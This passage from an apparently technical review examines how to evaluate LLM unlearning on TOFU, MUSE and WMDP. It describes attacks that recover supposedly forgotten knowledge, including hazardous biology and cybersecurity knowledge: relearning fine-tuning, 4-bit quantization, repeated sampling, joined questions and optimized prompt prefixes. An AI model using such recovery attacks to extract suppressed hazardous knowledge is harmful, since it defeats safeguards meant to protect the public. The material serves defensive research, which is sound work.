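If the retrained model gains 0.10 and the unlearned model gains 0.25, *R* is 0.4. The unlearned model presumably relearns faster because it retained some knowledge that the score did not detect.

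For quantization, they rounded the unlearned models to 4 bits and compared the scores before and after:

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{unlearned}}}{m'_{\text{unlearned}}},\; 1\right)$$

A score that doubles after rounding gets a *Q* of 0.5. (The paper reverses the labels "before" and "after", but only the order used here fits its statement that a rise counts against a score.) Overall robustness is the harmonic mean of *R* and *Q*, and the final mark is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness.

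| Score | Final mark | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
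| Membership, ZLib | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE with a jailbreak prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership, Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership, loss | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership, Min-K%++ | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Extraction strength ranks first and exact memorization second. Exact memorization is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees all the true tokens before them. The truth ratio separates the two groups of models best, but it often classes a model as unlearned even though the model can relearn the facts quickly. Membership scores also do well on faithfulness, apart from Min-K%++, but they change a great deal after rounding, as in MUSE, where rounding moved PrivLeak from one end of its scale to the other.

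The small differences in faithfulness probably mean little, because with 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04.

The robustness formulas also have weaknesses. *R* compares gains instead of final scores. If relearning raises the retrained model from 0.30 to 0.50 and an unlearned model from 0.10 to 0.50, *R* is only 0.5, although both models end with the same score and the recovery share is zero. *Q* leaves out the retrained model and has the same value for a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 as for a rise from 0.3 to 0.6. This may partly explain why scores based on raw probabilities do badly on *Q*.

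A later rerun supports the choice of extraction strength but not the truth ratio's third place. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied these checks to 20 scores and 150 unlearned models. Extraction strength got a final mark of 0.875. The truth ratio's faithfulness was again 0.947, but its final mark fell to 0.542 because its relearning mark was only 0.234. The paper's own score, which relies on copying internal activations between models, came first. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since extended the faithfulness check to models that process both images and text.

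### The best method depends on which scores count

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU. Their forgetting score combines extraction strength, exact memorization, the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer. It is higher when a model retains less knowledge. The privacy score measures how closely the model matches the retrained model on the four membership scores. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a check for gibberish in answers to forget-set questions.

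AltPO trains a model to prefer invented answers over the true ones, and the two Idk methods train it to answer "I don't know". UNDIAL lowers the probability of the forgotten tokens in a model's own predictions, then trains the model on the adjusted predictions. The last two columns of the table are harmonic means.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
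| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

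Gradient difference goes from last place to first when privacy is left out of the ranking. The ranking without privacy is the one to distrust, because it puts the retrained model, which never saw the data to be forgotten, behind six of the eight methods. The retrained model scores 0.47 by the same formula (the paper's table repeats the 0.58 from the three-part ranking). The ranking without privacy must therefore reward something other than forgetting, and here it rewards models for knowing even less than the retrained one.

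The three-part ranking penalizes that, but its privacy score depends on the four membership scores, three of which ranked lowest in the audit. SimNPO's first place is therefore not strong evidence of deep forgetting. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding restored much of the text SimNPO had removed on MUSE.

Privacy scores also depend on how researchers choose each method's settings. Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings per method and picked the best by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer would normally have no retrained model for measuring privacy. This favors settings that forget too much, so gradient difference and NPO might have scored better on privacy with gentler settings.

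TOFU's two original headline scores can mislead too. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that most methods greatly improved forget quality, but the resulting models still behaved differently from a retrained model, which is the target of unlearning. The paper took answers written by one retrained model and measured the probability other models assigned to them. Models retrained with a different random seed assigned similar probabilities, while unlearned models assigned much lower ones. Damage to the model or a habit of refusing could explain this gap as well as retained knowledge could.

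Model utility can rise after unlearning. *TULIP* (2026) cites an 8-billion-weight Llama model whose utility rose from 0.627 to 0.690. Unlearning had presumably not taught the model anything, but according to *TULIP*, it can raise the average by shifting the probabilities of retained answers, even if the written answers get no better. The paper therefore uses only the word overlap of the written answers, which brings back the problem that ROUGE gives higher scores to familiar phrasing.

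### Asking about two authors at once

Even a good score measures only how a model responds to the benchmark's questions. In the position paper *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made small changes to those questions that an ordinary user might make. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate questions to test forgotten and retained material. In their own tests, they joined the two kinds of question together.

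One prompt asks first for the author born in Astana on a certain date in 1952, Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should have forgotten. It then asks for the author born in Accra on a certain date in 1953, Adwoa Ampomah, whom the model should remember. The retrained model wrote vaguely about historical fiction instead of naming Abilov, but it named Ampomah correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals answered neither question. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognize questions about forgotten data and then garbles them, left the whole prompt unchanged, and the model named both authors.

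ECO's answer reveals knowledge that the usual test had missed. The refusal is a different failure, since it leaves the user without an answer about Ampomah and doesn't show whether the model retains knowledge of Abilov.

BLUR, the benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to 400 pairs of TOFU questions. The table shows how much of the original model's answer to the retained question reappears, measured by ROUGE-L recall.

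| Method | Retained question alone | Joined to a forgotten one |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| GA_KLR | 0.586 | 0.384 |
| NPO | 0.523 | 0.299 |
| NPO_KLR | 0.572 | 0.359 |
| SCRUB | 0.484 | 0.277 |

On joined questions, NPO loses 43% of its score, while GA, which starts much lower, loses only 5%. But BLUR does not report how much the original and retrained models lose. Some of the drop may come from asking two things at once, which can change how a model words its answers.

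Some changes to the questions improve accuracy. Hu, Kale and colleagues also replaced a wrong option in general-knowledge questions from MMLU with a term from the forget set. Models that had unlearned TOFU authors then did slightly better, probably because the new option was easy to rule out. Accuracy after GA rose from 45.0% to 50.3%.

Rewording the questions can also reveal hidden knowledge. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrased prompts raised the scores of some unlearned models tenfold.

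Thaker and colleagues also built a filter that gets an almost perfect result on TOFU without changing the model, which therefore retains all its knowledge of the forget-set authors. The filter searches each question and answer for the full name of one of these authors and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. It blocked every forget-set answer on the 1% and 5% splits and 99.7% on the 10% split, where it missed one pair that contained only a surname. It blocked no answers about retained authors.

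### When a test reports knowledge that is not there

Scores are most likely to overstate retained knowledge when a test accepts guesses, which the retrained TOFU model often gets right, as *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also found. The effect is even larger in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), which tests models that handle images and text. Its retrained model answered 77% to 85% of the forget-set questions correctly, because it could infer some of the answers from retained data. A model that scored 80% might therefore have forgotten everything it should. The same paper also found that shuffling the answer options revealed retained knowledge in models with low scores.

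A test that fine-tunes the model can also teach it the knowledge the test is supposed to detect. Feng and colleagues, who include three of TOFU's five creators, turned TOFU's invented author profiles into 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, although it had never seen those facts. Feng and colleagues conclude that the profiles share patterns, so fine-tuning on retained authors can improve a model's answers about forgotten ones. Some of the gain may also come from practice with multiple-choice questions.

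This is a serious objection to any relearning experiment without a control, even one that follows Hu and colleagues' rule of keeping the answers out of the fine-tuning text. It does not undermine Yoon and colleagues' experiment with authors' names, because a retrained model had the same chance to learn the patterns and recovered no names.

Prompts can add information as well. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that puts an optimized string of 100 tokens before each question in the biology part of WMDP. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold up to

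$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits},$$

while specifying the right option for 55% of nearly 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. In principle, then, the string could contain the answers that the attack seems to extract. In practice this is unlikely, because the attackers optimized the string on fewer than ten questions and had no way to encode the answers to all the others.

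Their experiment is better evidence, but it is ambiguous. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimize a string on that model. When they gave the string to the ordinary version of the model, that version's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information from the overfitted model, or it may have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had.

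Feng and colleagues propose that researchers state and limit how much information an attack could add. They also recommend testing the same knowledge in several question formats. Where a retrained model exists, applying the same attack to it measures how much information the attack actually adds, not just the maximum it could add.

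## The same tests on unlearned hazardous knowledge

Researchers have tested unlearning on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, in several of the same ways as on TOFU and MUSE. Relearning also undoes unlearning on WMDP. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, which brought back a lot of news and book text, has had almost no effect on WMDP. Because WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, its scores are weaker evidence of what a model has kept.

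### Relearning from text without the answers

Hu and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, then fine-tuned it on general text about related subjects. As in their TOFU and Harry Potter experiments, the text did not contain the answers to the test questions. They removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 score the model's answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores for models unlearned with LoRA layers. The original model scored 5.92.

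| Method | Unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

After relearning, all three models scored within a point of the original, but not all of that gain reflects hazardous knowledge. GPT-4 gave higher scores for relevance and readability as well as correctness. In one example, the relearned model got a 6 for a general essay about smart homes, which a model with no hazardous knowledge could write, while the original model's more direct answer got a 7. NPO's average before relearning was 1.00, the lowest possible score, and the sample answers from unlearned models are mostly repeated fragments, so part of the gain comes from the models writing fluent English again.

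A multiple-choice test suggests that fluency isn't the whole explanation. After GA, accuracy was 24.7%, about chance. Fine-tuning on gibberish left it at 25.1%, while relevant text raised it to 47.8% in English and 43.8% in German. The German result counts against the view that similar wording matters more than subject, since German text shares little wording with English questions. But Yoon and colleagues found that close relevance wasn't essential either. When they repeated BLUR's WMDP test on an NPO model, moderately relevant text overtook highly relevant text after two steps of fine-tuning.

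With RMU, the same kind of relearning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original model's 51.8%, but raised the average score for written answers only from 1.89 to 2.24. Most of those answers still repeated a single token. A version of the attack tailored to RMU raised the written score to 4.84, so the model probably still had knowledge that its written answers did not show after ordinary relearning.

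### Repeated sampling

Reisizadeh and colleagues applied leak@k to Zephyr models unlearned on WMDP's biology questions. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers. The multiple-choice score of the model unlearned with RMU rose with *k*, and top-p again mattered more than temperature.

That rise is weak evidence of retained knowledge. With four options, a model that guesses at random gives the right answer at least once in *k* attempts with probability

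$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k,$$

which is already 0.90 for eight attempts. The written answers are more informative because they can't be guessed so easily. RMU leaked almost nothing with temperature and top-p both at 0.2, and clearly more as *k* grew with both at 1. Even here, a retrained model might also produce some correct answers, as it did on TOFU and News.

The multiple-choice score of the model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% no matter how many answers Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled. Random guessing would have raised the score as they sampled more, so the model was not guessing. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when asked to write an answer, it produced gibberish. The constant score therefore reflects a model that has stopped answering properly, and does not show whether the knowledge is gone.

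Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found the same damage in a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO reduced the scores of all four answer letters to similarly low values, while RMU mainly changed their ranking.

### One relearning test on WMDP and MUSE

Comparing separate studies mixes differences between benchmarks with differences in models, methods and attacks. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, reduce this problem by applying NPO, and the same kind of relearning, to WMDP biology and to both parts of MUSE. They also tried to make NPO more robust with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights that still forget after a small change:

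$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here δ is the worst change to the weights within a distance ρ, and λ sets the importance of the retain set. For small ρ, the first part is approximately

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|,$$

so SAM penalizes a steep forget loss as well as a high one. If the loss is flat around the unlearned weights, relearning should have to move them farther to undo the forgetting.

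The table compares plain NPO with NPO plus SAM. The WMDP row shows the strongest of the single-pass relearning tests.

| Score | NPO, unlearned | NPO, relearned | With SAM, unlearned | With SAM, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, accuracy | 26% | 63% | 26% | 55% |
| News, VerbMem | 0.0 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 51.5 |
| News, KnowMem | 43.9 | 57.6 | 42.3 | 54.7 |
| Books, VerbMem | 0.0 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 58.4 |
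| Books, KnowMem | 0.0 | 45.3 | 0.0 | 38.3 |

Plain NPO fails in all three cases. On WMDP, relearning brings the model almost back to its original accuracy. On News, it raises VerbMem to 56.6, close to the original model's 58.3, and on Books to 67.5, compared with the original's 99.6. SAM helps in all three cases, but only partly. Its benefit on WMDP is largest after two passes over 20 documents, when accuracy reaches 60% with plain NPO and 37% with SAM.

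These numbers overstate what the models had kept, because the relearning text came from the forget set. Fan, Jia and colleagues did not run the relearning on a retrained model, although MUSE provides one. If we instead use the retrained model's VerbMem scores without relearning, the recovery share for plain NPO is 0.95 on News and 0.62 on Books. The true shares are probably lower, since a retrained model would also have learned something from the text.

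The attacks also differed in size. On WMDP, the relearning text was a few dozen documents. For MUSE, the paper gives 75 to 125 passages in one place and 200 to 600 in another. The table therefore shows that NPO's forgetting is fragile on both benchmarks, but not which one it is more fragile on.

Lang and colleagues, whose quantization results on MUSE showed that the optimizer matters, also tested relearning on MUSE Books (a novel), WMDP (hazardous biology) and TOFU (invented authors). On all three, models unlearned with a gradient-free optimizer initially forgot less than those unlearned with Adam, but resisted relearning better. Alternating the two optimizers kept most of that resistance without weakening the initial forgetting. Since the loss function stayed the same, the way a method updates the weights can change how shallow its forgetting is.

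### Rounding to 4 bits gives a different result

Fan, Wang and colleagues also rounded the weights of models unlearned with NPO and RMU on MUSE Books and WMDP. The table gives KnowMem for Books and accuracy for WMDP and MMLU, a general-knowledge exam used to measure retained ability.

| Score | Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, forget set | NPO | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.3 |
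| Books, forget set | RMU | 24.4 | 24.1 | 8.2 |
| Books, retain set | NPO | 55.3 | 52.9 | 48.8 |
| Books, retain set | RMU | 59.6 | 55.8 | 25.8 |
| WMDP | NPO | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| WMDP | RMU | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| MMLU | NPO | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| MMLU | RMU | 60% | 59% | 56% |

Quantizing the model to 4 bits raises NPO's score on the novels from 2.1 to 30.3 but doesn't change its WMDP score. Fan, Wang and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to quantization depends on the benchmark and the unlearning objective.

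Most of NPO's rise on Books only brings it up to the level of a model that never saw the novels. In the earlier MUSE experiments on quantization, a retrained model rounded to 4 bits scored 24.1 on the same measure and the original scored 36.8. Relative to those two scores, the recovery share is about 0.5, but this estimate is rough because the two experiments may have used different quantizers.

Other tests support the WMDP result. Fan, Wang and colleagues repeated their test with the larger Qwen2.5-14B, and rounding left NPO at 36% and moved RMU from 32% to 29%. *RA²* (2026), which proposes a method meant to protect knowledge close to the forget set, reports that WMDP scores hardly changed at 8 or 4 bits. In *RepSelect* (2026), rounding and fine-tuning on harmless text raised the probability of correct biology answers by at most 0.1 points after unlearning with the paper's own method. For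 every method the paper tested, direct relearning on text from the hazardous domain was at least as strong an attack.

Forgetting isn't necessarily deeper on WMDP, since relearning undoes the same kind of NPO unlearning. Rounding only tests whether the update to the weights is large enough to survive it. On News, rounding restored lost general ability along with the forgotten text, as expected if it erased much of the update. On WMDP, NPO's MMLU score stayed at 46%, well below RMU's 60%, so the damage to general ability survived rounding along with the forgetting. The simplest explanation is that the WMDP update was larger. Fan, Wang and colleagues tried learning rates up to five times the usual MUSE value.

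### Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks

Fine-tuning on unrelated text, such as school mathematics problems or film reviews, cannot teach a model hazardous biology, whereas ordinary relearning might. Fan, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned Qwen models on three unrelated tasks and on the forget set.

| Method | Unlearned | Mathematics | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
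| NPO | 36% | 60% | 70% | 53% | 69% |
| RMU | 32% | 32% | 35% | 36% | 79% |

NPO's accuracy on WMDP rose as much after training on pairs of sentences as after training on the forget set, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed for those answers. Some of that knowledge may have been ordinary biology, which NPO had made unusable along with much else. For example, the NPO model scored zero on the mathematics problems before the fine-tuning, while the RMU model scored 90%.

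The unrelated tasks had little effect on RMU, but the forget set restored more knowledge in RMU than in NPO. RMU's forgetting would therefore look deep in a test that used only unrelated text, but slightly shallower than NPO's in a test that used only the forget set.

The effect also occurs on MUSE. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned NPO models on six unrelated tasks, including the three above. After one, a pronoun-resolution task, KnowMem on the forget set reached 65.0, slightly above the original model's usual score on either MUSE corpus. VerbMem on News also rose sharply. The paper's method trains the model so that fine-tuning on other tasks disturbs the forgetting less. It lowered the KnowMem score to 48.7 and kept VerbMem on News at zero after nearly every task.

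### Why the benchmarks are hard to compare

The largest obstacle to running these tests on hazardous knowledge is the lack of a retrained model to compare against. If random guessing (25%) is the target instead, Hu and colleagues' relearned RMU model, which scores 48.1%, has a recovery share of 0.86. If a retrained model could score 40% from textbook biology, the share would be 0.69, and lower still if that model also improved during relearning. Using 25% as the target therefore makes forgetting look shallower than it is.

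WMDP also tests knowledge of a field, while TOFU and MUSE test knowledge of particular profiles, articles and books. General knowledge of science may be enough to answer a WMDP question or rule out some of its options, but it doesn't help with a question about the name of an invented author in TOFU. If unlearning damages a model's general knowledge of science and relearning restores it, the WMDP score can therefore rise even if no specifically hazardous knowledge has returned.

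A mismatch between training and testing can have a similar effect. The biology forget set consists largely of scientific papers, while the test consists of questions. Hu and colleagues found that common methods failed to remove the knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and suggest that unlearning the content of papers may not carry over to answering questions. Fan, Wang and colleagues brought the same model down to 28% with NPO, so the failure is not inevitable. Still, the training may never have targeted some of the knowledge that seems to return on WMDP.

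Multiple-choice scoring can distort the result in either direction. Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, which makes RMU's forgetting look shallower in Hu and colleagues' multiple-choice test than in their written one. But a model that has stopped choosing between the options scores about 25% regardless of what it knows. In Fan, Wang and colleagues' tests of twelve methods, NPO and RMU had similar multiple-choice scores, but 2% of NPO's written answers implied the correct one, compared with 16% of RMU's and 70% of the original model's. The figure was 38% for ELM, which steers the model toward a novice's answers.

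WMDP also has no counterpart to VerbMem, the MUSE test of word-for-word continuation. Some of the largest rebounds on MUSE were on that test, and a multiple-choice test would miss a similar recovery of memorized passages from scientific papers.

Most work on WMDP uses RMU, while GA and NPO are the most common methods on TOFU and MUSE. In Fan, Jia and colleagues' experiments, relearning undid RMU's forgetting faster than that of the other two methods they tested. This may be because RMU changed only three of the model's 32 layers, while relearning could change all of them.

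TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune a model on the data it will later forget, whereas WMDP starts from a released model whose knowledge mostly comes from pretraining. Fan, Wang and colleagues found that the fine-tuning on TOFU and News had already made the models much worse at following instructions. General-ability scores after unlearning on these two benchmarks therefore include damage from the fine-tuning.

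### Do the methods or the setting make forgetting shallow?

Hu and colleagues attribute shallow forgetting to the methods, arguing that current approximate unlearning suppresses a model's outputs without removing the underlying knowledge, whatever the subject. The relearning results support them, since GA and NPO fail on invented authors, novels and hazardous knowledge. Further support comes from changing the method while keeping the data fixed, since SAM and a different optimizer both made forgetting more durable on WMDP and on MUSE. The method of Di Gennaro and colleagues also kept most of its forgetting on MUSE after 4-bit rounding, so rounding does not inevitably restore the knowledge there.

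The evidence for SAM is mixed, however. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tested it on WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and Years, a set of questions about the dates of historical events. SAM's benefits were small and inconsistent, and it often made the model less useful. The paper's own addition, which targets the minor components of a model's internal representations, reduced recovery on all three datasets, including Years, which is harmless. This is again what one would expect if the weakness lay in the methods.

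Fan, Wang and colleagues' rounding test is the best evidence that the setting matters. They report that removing particular content on MUSE was much less stable than removing knowledge on WMDP. If so, this counts against the idea that shallow forgetting is limited to hazardous knowledge, because the hazardous knowledge was the part that stayed hidden.

But the two halves of that test used different base models and training settings as well as different data. These choices can affect results even within one benchmark, as the conflicting quantization results for GA_KLR on Books showed. Fan, Wang and colleagues' result could therefore be due to the size of the weight changes rather than the kind of knowledge. To find out which, researchers would have to unlearn both kinds of data from the same base model, with weight changes of similar size, and then round the weights of the resulting models.

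## Facts learned in fine-tuning and facts learned in pretraining

TOFU and MUSE use fine-tuning to teach the model the facts it must later forget, while the facts in WMDP come mostly from pretraining. Real deletion requests will often concern pretraining data too, so results on TOFU and MUSE may not fully apply to them.

Those results could support opposite conclusions about pretrained facts. Inserted facts may be easier to remove because the model learned them last and from only a few texts. If even these facts return, pretrained facts should return at least as readily. But inserted facts may return because a little fine-tuning followed by a little unlearning leaves the weights close to those of the original model. Their return would then be partly a product of the set-up, and pretrained facts might stay forgotten. A test that treats both kinds of fact alike could show which explanation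 is right.

### Why inserted facts should be easier to remove

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states the first view mathematically. Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the weights before any facts are inserted, and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes. Subtracting Δ from the fine-tuned weights gives θ<sub>0</sub>, the weights of a model that never learned the inserted facts and still has everything it learned in pretraining. A perfect solution therefore exists, though an unlearning method may not find it.

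For pretrained facts, there is no earlier model to return to. Under certain assumptions, forgetting them lowers the model's score on other knowledge by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}.$$

Here γ is how far the score on the unwanted facts has to fall, and *K* is the fastest this score can change as the weights move. The weights must therefore move at least γ/*K*. The constant μ sets how steeply other knowledge declines with that distance, and ε<sub>0</sub> allows for a small initial improvement. With γ and *K* at 1, μ at 0.2 and ε<sub>0</sub> at 0.02, the loss is at least 0.08. Doubling γ raises this minimum to 0.36.

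This bound assumes that moving the weights in any direction from their pretrained values harms other knowledge, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Restoring the pretrained weights θ<sub>0</sub> can remove inserted facts without harming other knowledge, but not in TOFU or MUSE. There, the same fine-tuning inserted both the forget set and the retain set, so restoring θ<sub>0</sub> would also delete the authors and articles that the model is supposed to keep.

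### Inserted facts are easier to disturb

Chew and colleagues also compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones in models that process both images and text. They used fine-tuning to teach the models about 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks, then applied NPO with identical settings to the real and invented subjects. Knowledge of the invented subjects collapsed within the first pass over the forget set, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap averaged over eight methods was smaller, because some methods caused hardly any forgetting and others ruined the model.

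Unlearning real subjects also tended to lower scores on subjects the model was meant to retain. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, NPO lowered the word-overlap score on text-only questions from 70.5 to 22.8 for the forgotten subjects and from 68.8 to 23.5 for the retained ones. Gradient difference was far more selective on these questions, scoring 0 for the forgotten subjects and 81.5 for the retained ones, but it cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures of the retained subjects from 72% to 48%.

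Some of the forgetting was obviously shallow. After RMU, another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, correctly answered only 2.5% of multiple-choice questions that showed a picture of a subject it was meant to forget, down from 88.8%. When the questions gave the subject's name instead, accuracy was still 83.9%, so the model had kept the facts but lost the link between them and the picture.

*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger difference in how much forgetting harmed the model's other abilities. They made LLaVA-1.5-13B forget either 50 invented people or 20 celebrities that it knew well. Forgetting the invented people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%, while forgetting the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%. Differences in training may explain part of this gap, since *PULSE* mentions LoRA layers only for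 the invented people. Training choices mattered in another of its tests, where GA lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 48.8 when it updated only the language model, but only to 71.1 when it also updated the part that connects the language model to the image encoder.

In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) used the text-only model Llama-2-7B to compare 20 of TOFU's invented authors with 20 celebrities the model already knew. Each person had 20 questions, and the researchers unlearned one person at a time with five methods. They conclude that people learned in fine-tuning are more vulnerable than people learned in pretraining, but their evidence concerns the people the model was supposed to remember. When they unlearned an invented author, three of the methods damaged knowledge of the other invented authors more than knowledge of unrelated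 facts. When they unlearned a celebrity, knowledge of other people declined about as much as everything else.

The table shows roughly how large this damage is in the chat version of the model. It gives ROUGE scores after unlearning one invented author, averaged over 20 authors.

| Method | Other invented authors | Trivia (retain set) | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
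| GA | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Gradient difference | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| GA_KLR | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| NPO_GDR | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Training to refuse | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Refusal training mostly taught the model to refuse questions about any invented author. It looks the most destructive method, but the model still gave the correct answers about other authors an average probability of 0.72. The other scores are also hard to interpret, because TOFU's authors resemble each other far more than they resemble trivia questions. The retain set here contained only trivia, so nothing protected the facts about the other authors. The model may therefore have lost those facts because they resemble the target facts, as well as because it learned them late.

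These three studies measure how quickly facts disappear and what else disappears with them. They don't test whether the facts come back.

### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearned facts could be recovered, both those learned in fine-tuning and those learned in pretraining. They unlearned a set of facts from Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that give no clues about each other. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If a model relearns the first date and then also gives the second, it must have kept the second through unlearning.

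The unlearning text consisted of plain sentences that GPT-4o wrote in several wordings, while fine-tuning and testing used four-option questions. Each run used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. Deeb and Roger compared gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. Their main results include only models whose accuracy on the retain set fell by 5% or less.

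Their recovery rate divides the unlearned model's accuracy by the original model's, after both have had the same fine-tuning:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

| Facts | Learned in | Example | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of historical events | Pretraining | Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 | Above 88% for all three methods |
| MMLU, general knowledge | Pretraining | A wattmeter's moving coil needs a high resistance | Above 88% for all three methods |
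| WMDP without overlapping questions | Pretraining | A Linux mode restricts which system calls a process can make | Above 88% for all three methods |
| Random birthdays | Fine-tuning | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | High for RMU, below 35% for the other two |

This rate is measured from zero, whereas the recovery share is measured from the score of a model that never knew the facts. The retain set contains none of the birthdays, so Llama 3 before they were inserted serves as the retrained model. After the same fine-tuning, it scored at most 31.2%. A recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, which puts the recovery share at no more than 0.06. By this test, gradient difference and training on wrong answers had removed nearly all the birthdays.

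The pretrained facts have no such reference. If the original model scored 70% and guessing gives 25%, a recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a share of 0.81. However, guessing may be too low a baseline here, as on WMDP.

The need to protect other knowledge does not explain why the pretrained facts survived, because fine-tuning often brought them back even after unlearning without a retain term. With RMU, the historical dates returned even after unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

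### Could the test have missed the birthdays?

A low recovery rate might only mean that the test is bad at finding inserted facts. Deeb and Roger checked this with a model they built to hide birthdays. They inserted the birthdays by training only the first half of the model's layers until accuracy reached 98%. They then used gradient difference to unlearn some of the birthdays, training only the second half of the layers, so the facts had to remain in the first half.

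Unlearning lowered accuracy on those birthdays to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. If we take 98% as the original model's score and 31.2% as the retrained model's, the recovery share is 0.78. The test can therefore find inserted facts still in the weights. Its failure to recover the birthdays in the ordinary experiment is good evidence that most of them had been removed from the weights. However, Deeb and Roger note that the test could miss facts if a model stored each one in a different place.

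The ordinary birthday experiment was also about as easy as unlearning can be. The model had to forget every birthday, so undoing the whole insertion would have been a perfect solution. TOFU and MUSE don't allow this. In the hidden-birthday experiment, the model also had to keep some birthdays while forgetting others, and Deeb and Roger needed many attempts before the unlearning worked.

The birthday result has changed since an earlier version of the paper. In that version, a few names mistakenly appeared twice with different birthdays, and fine-tuning brought back the unlearned facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. It is unclear why a few duplicates would matter so much, and the evidence comes from only one dataset of inserted facts.

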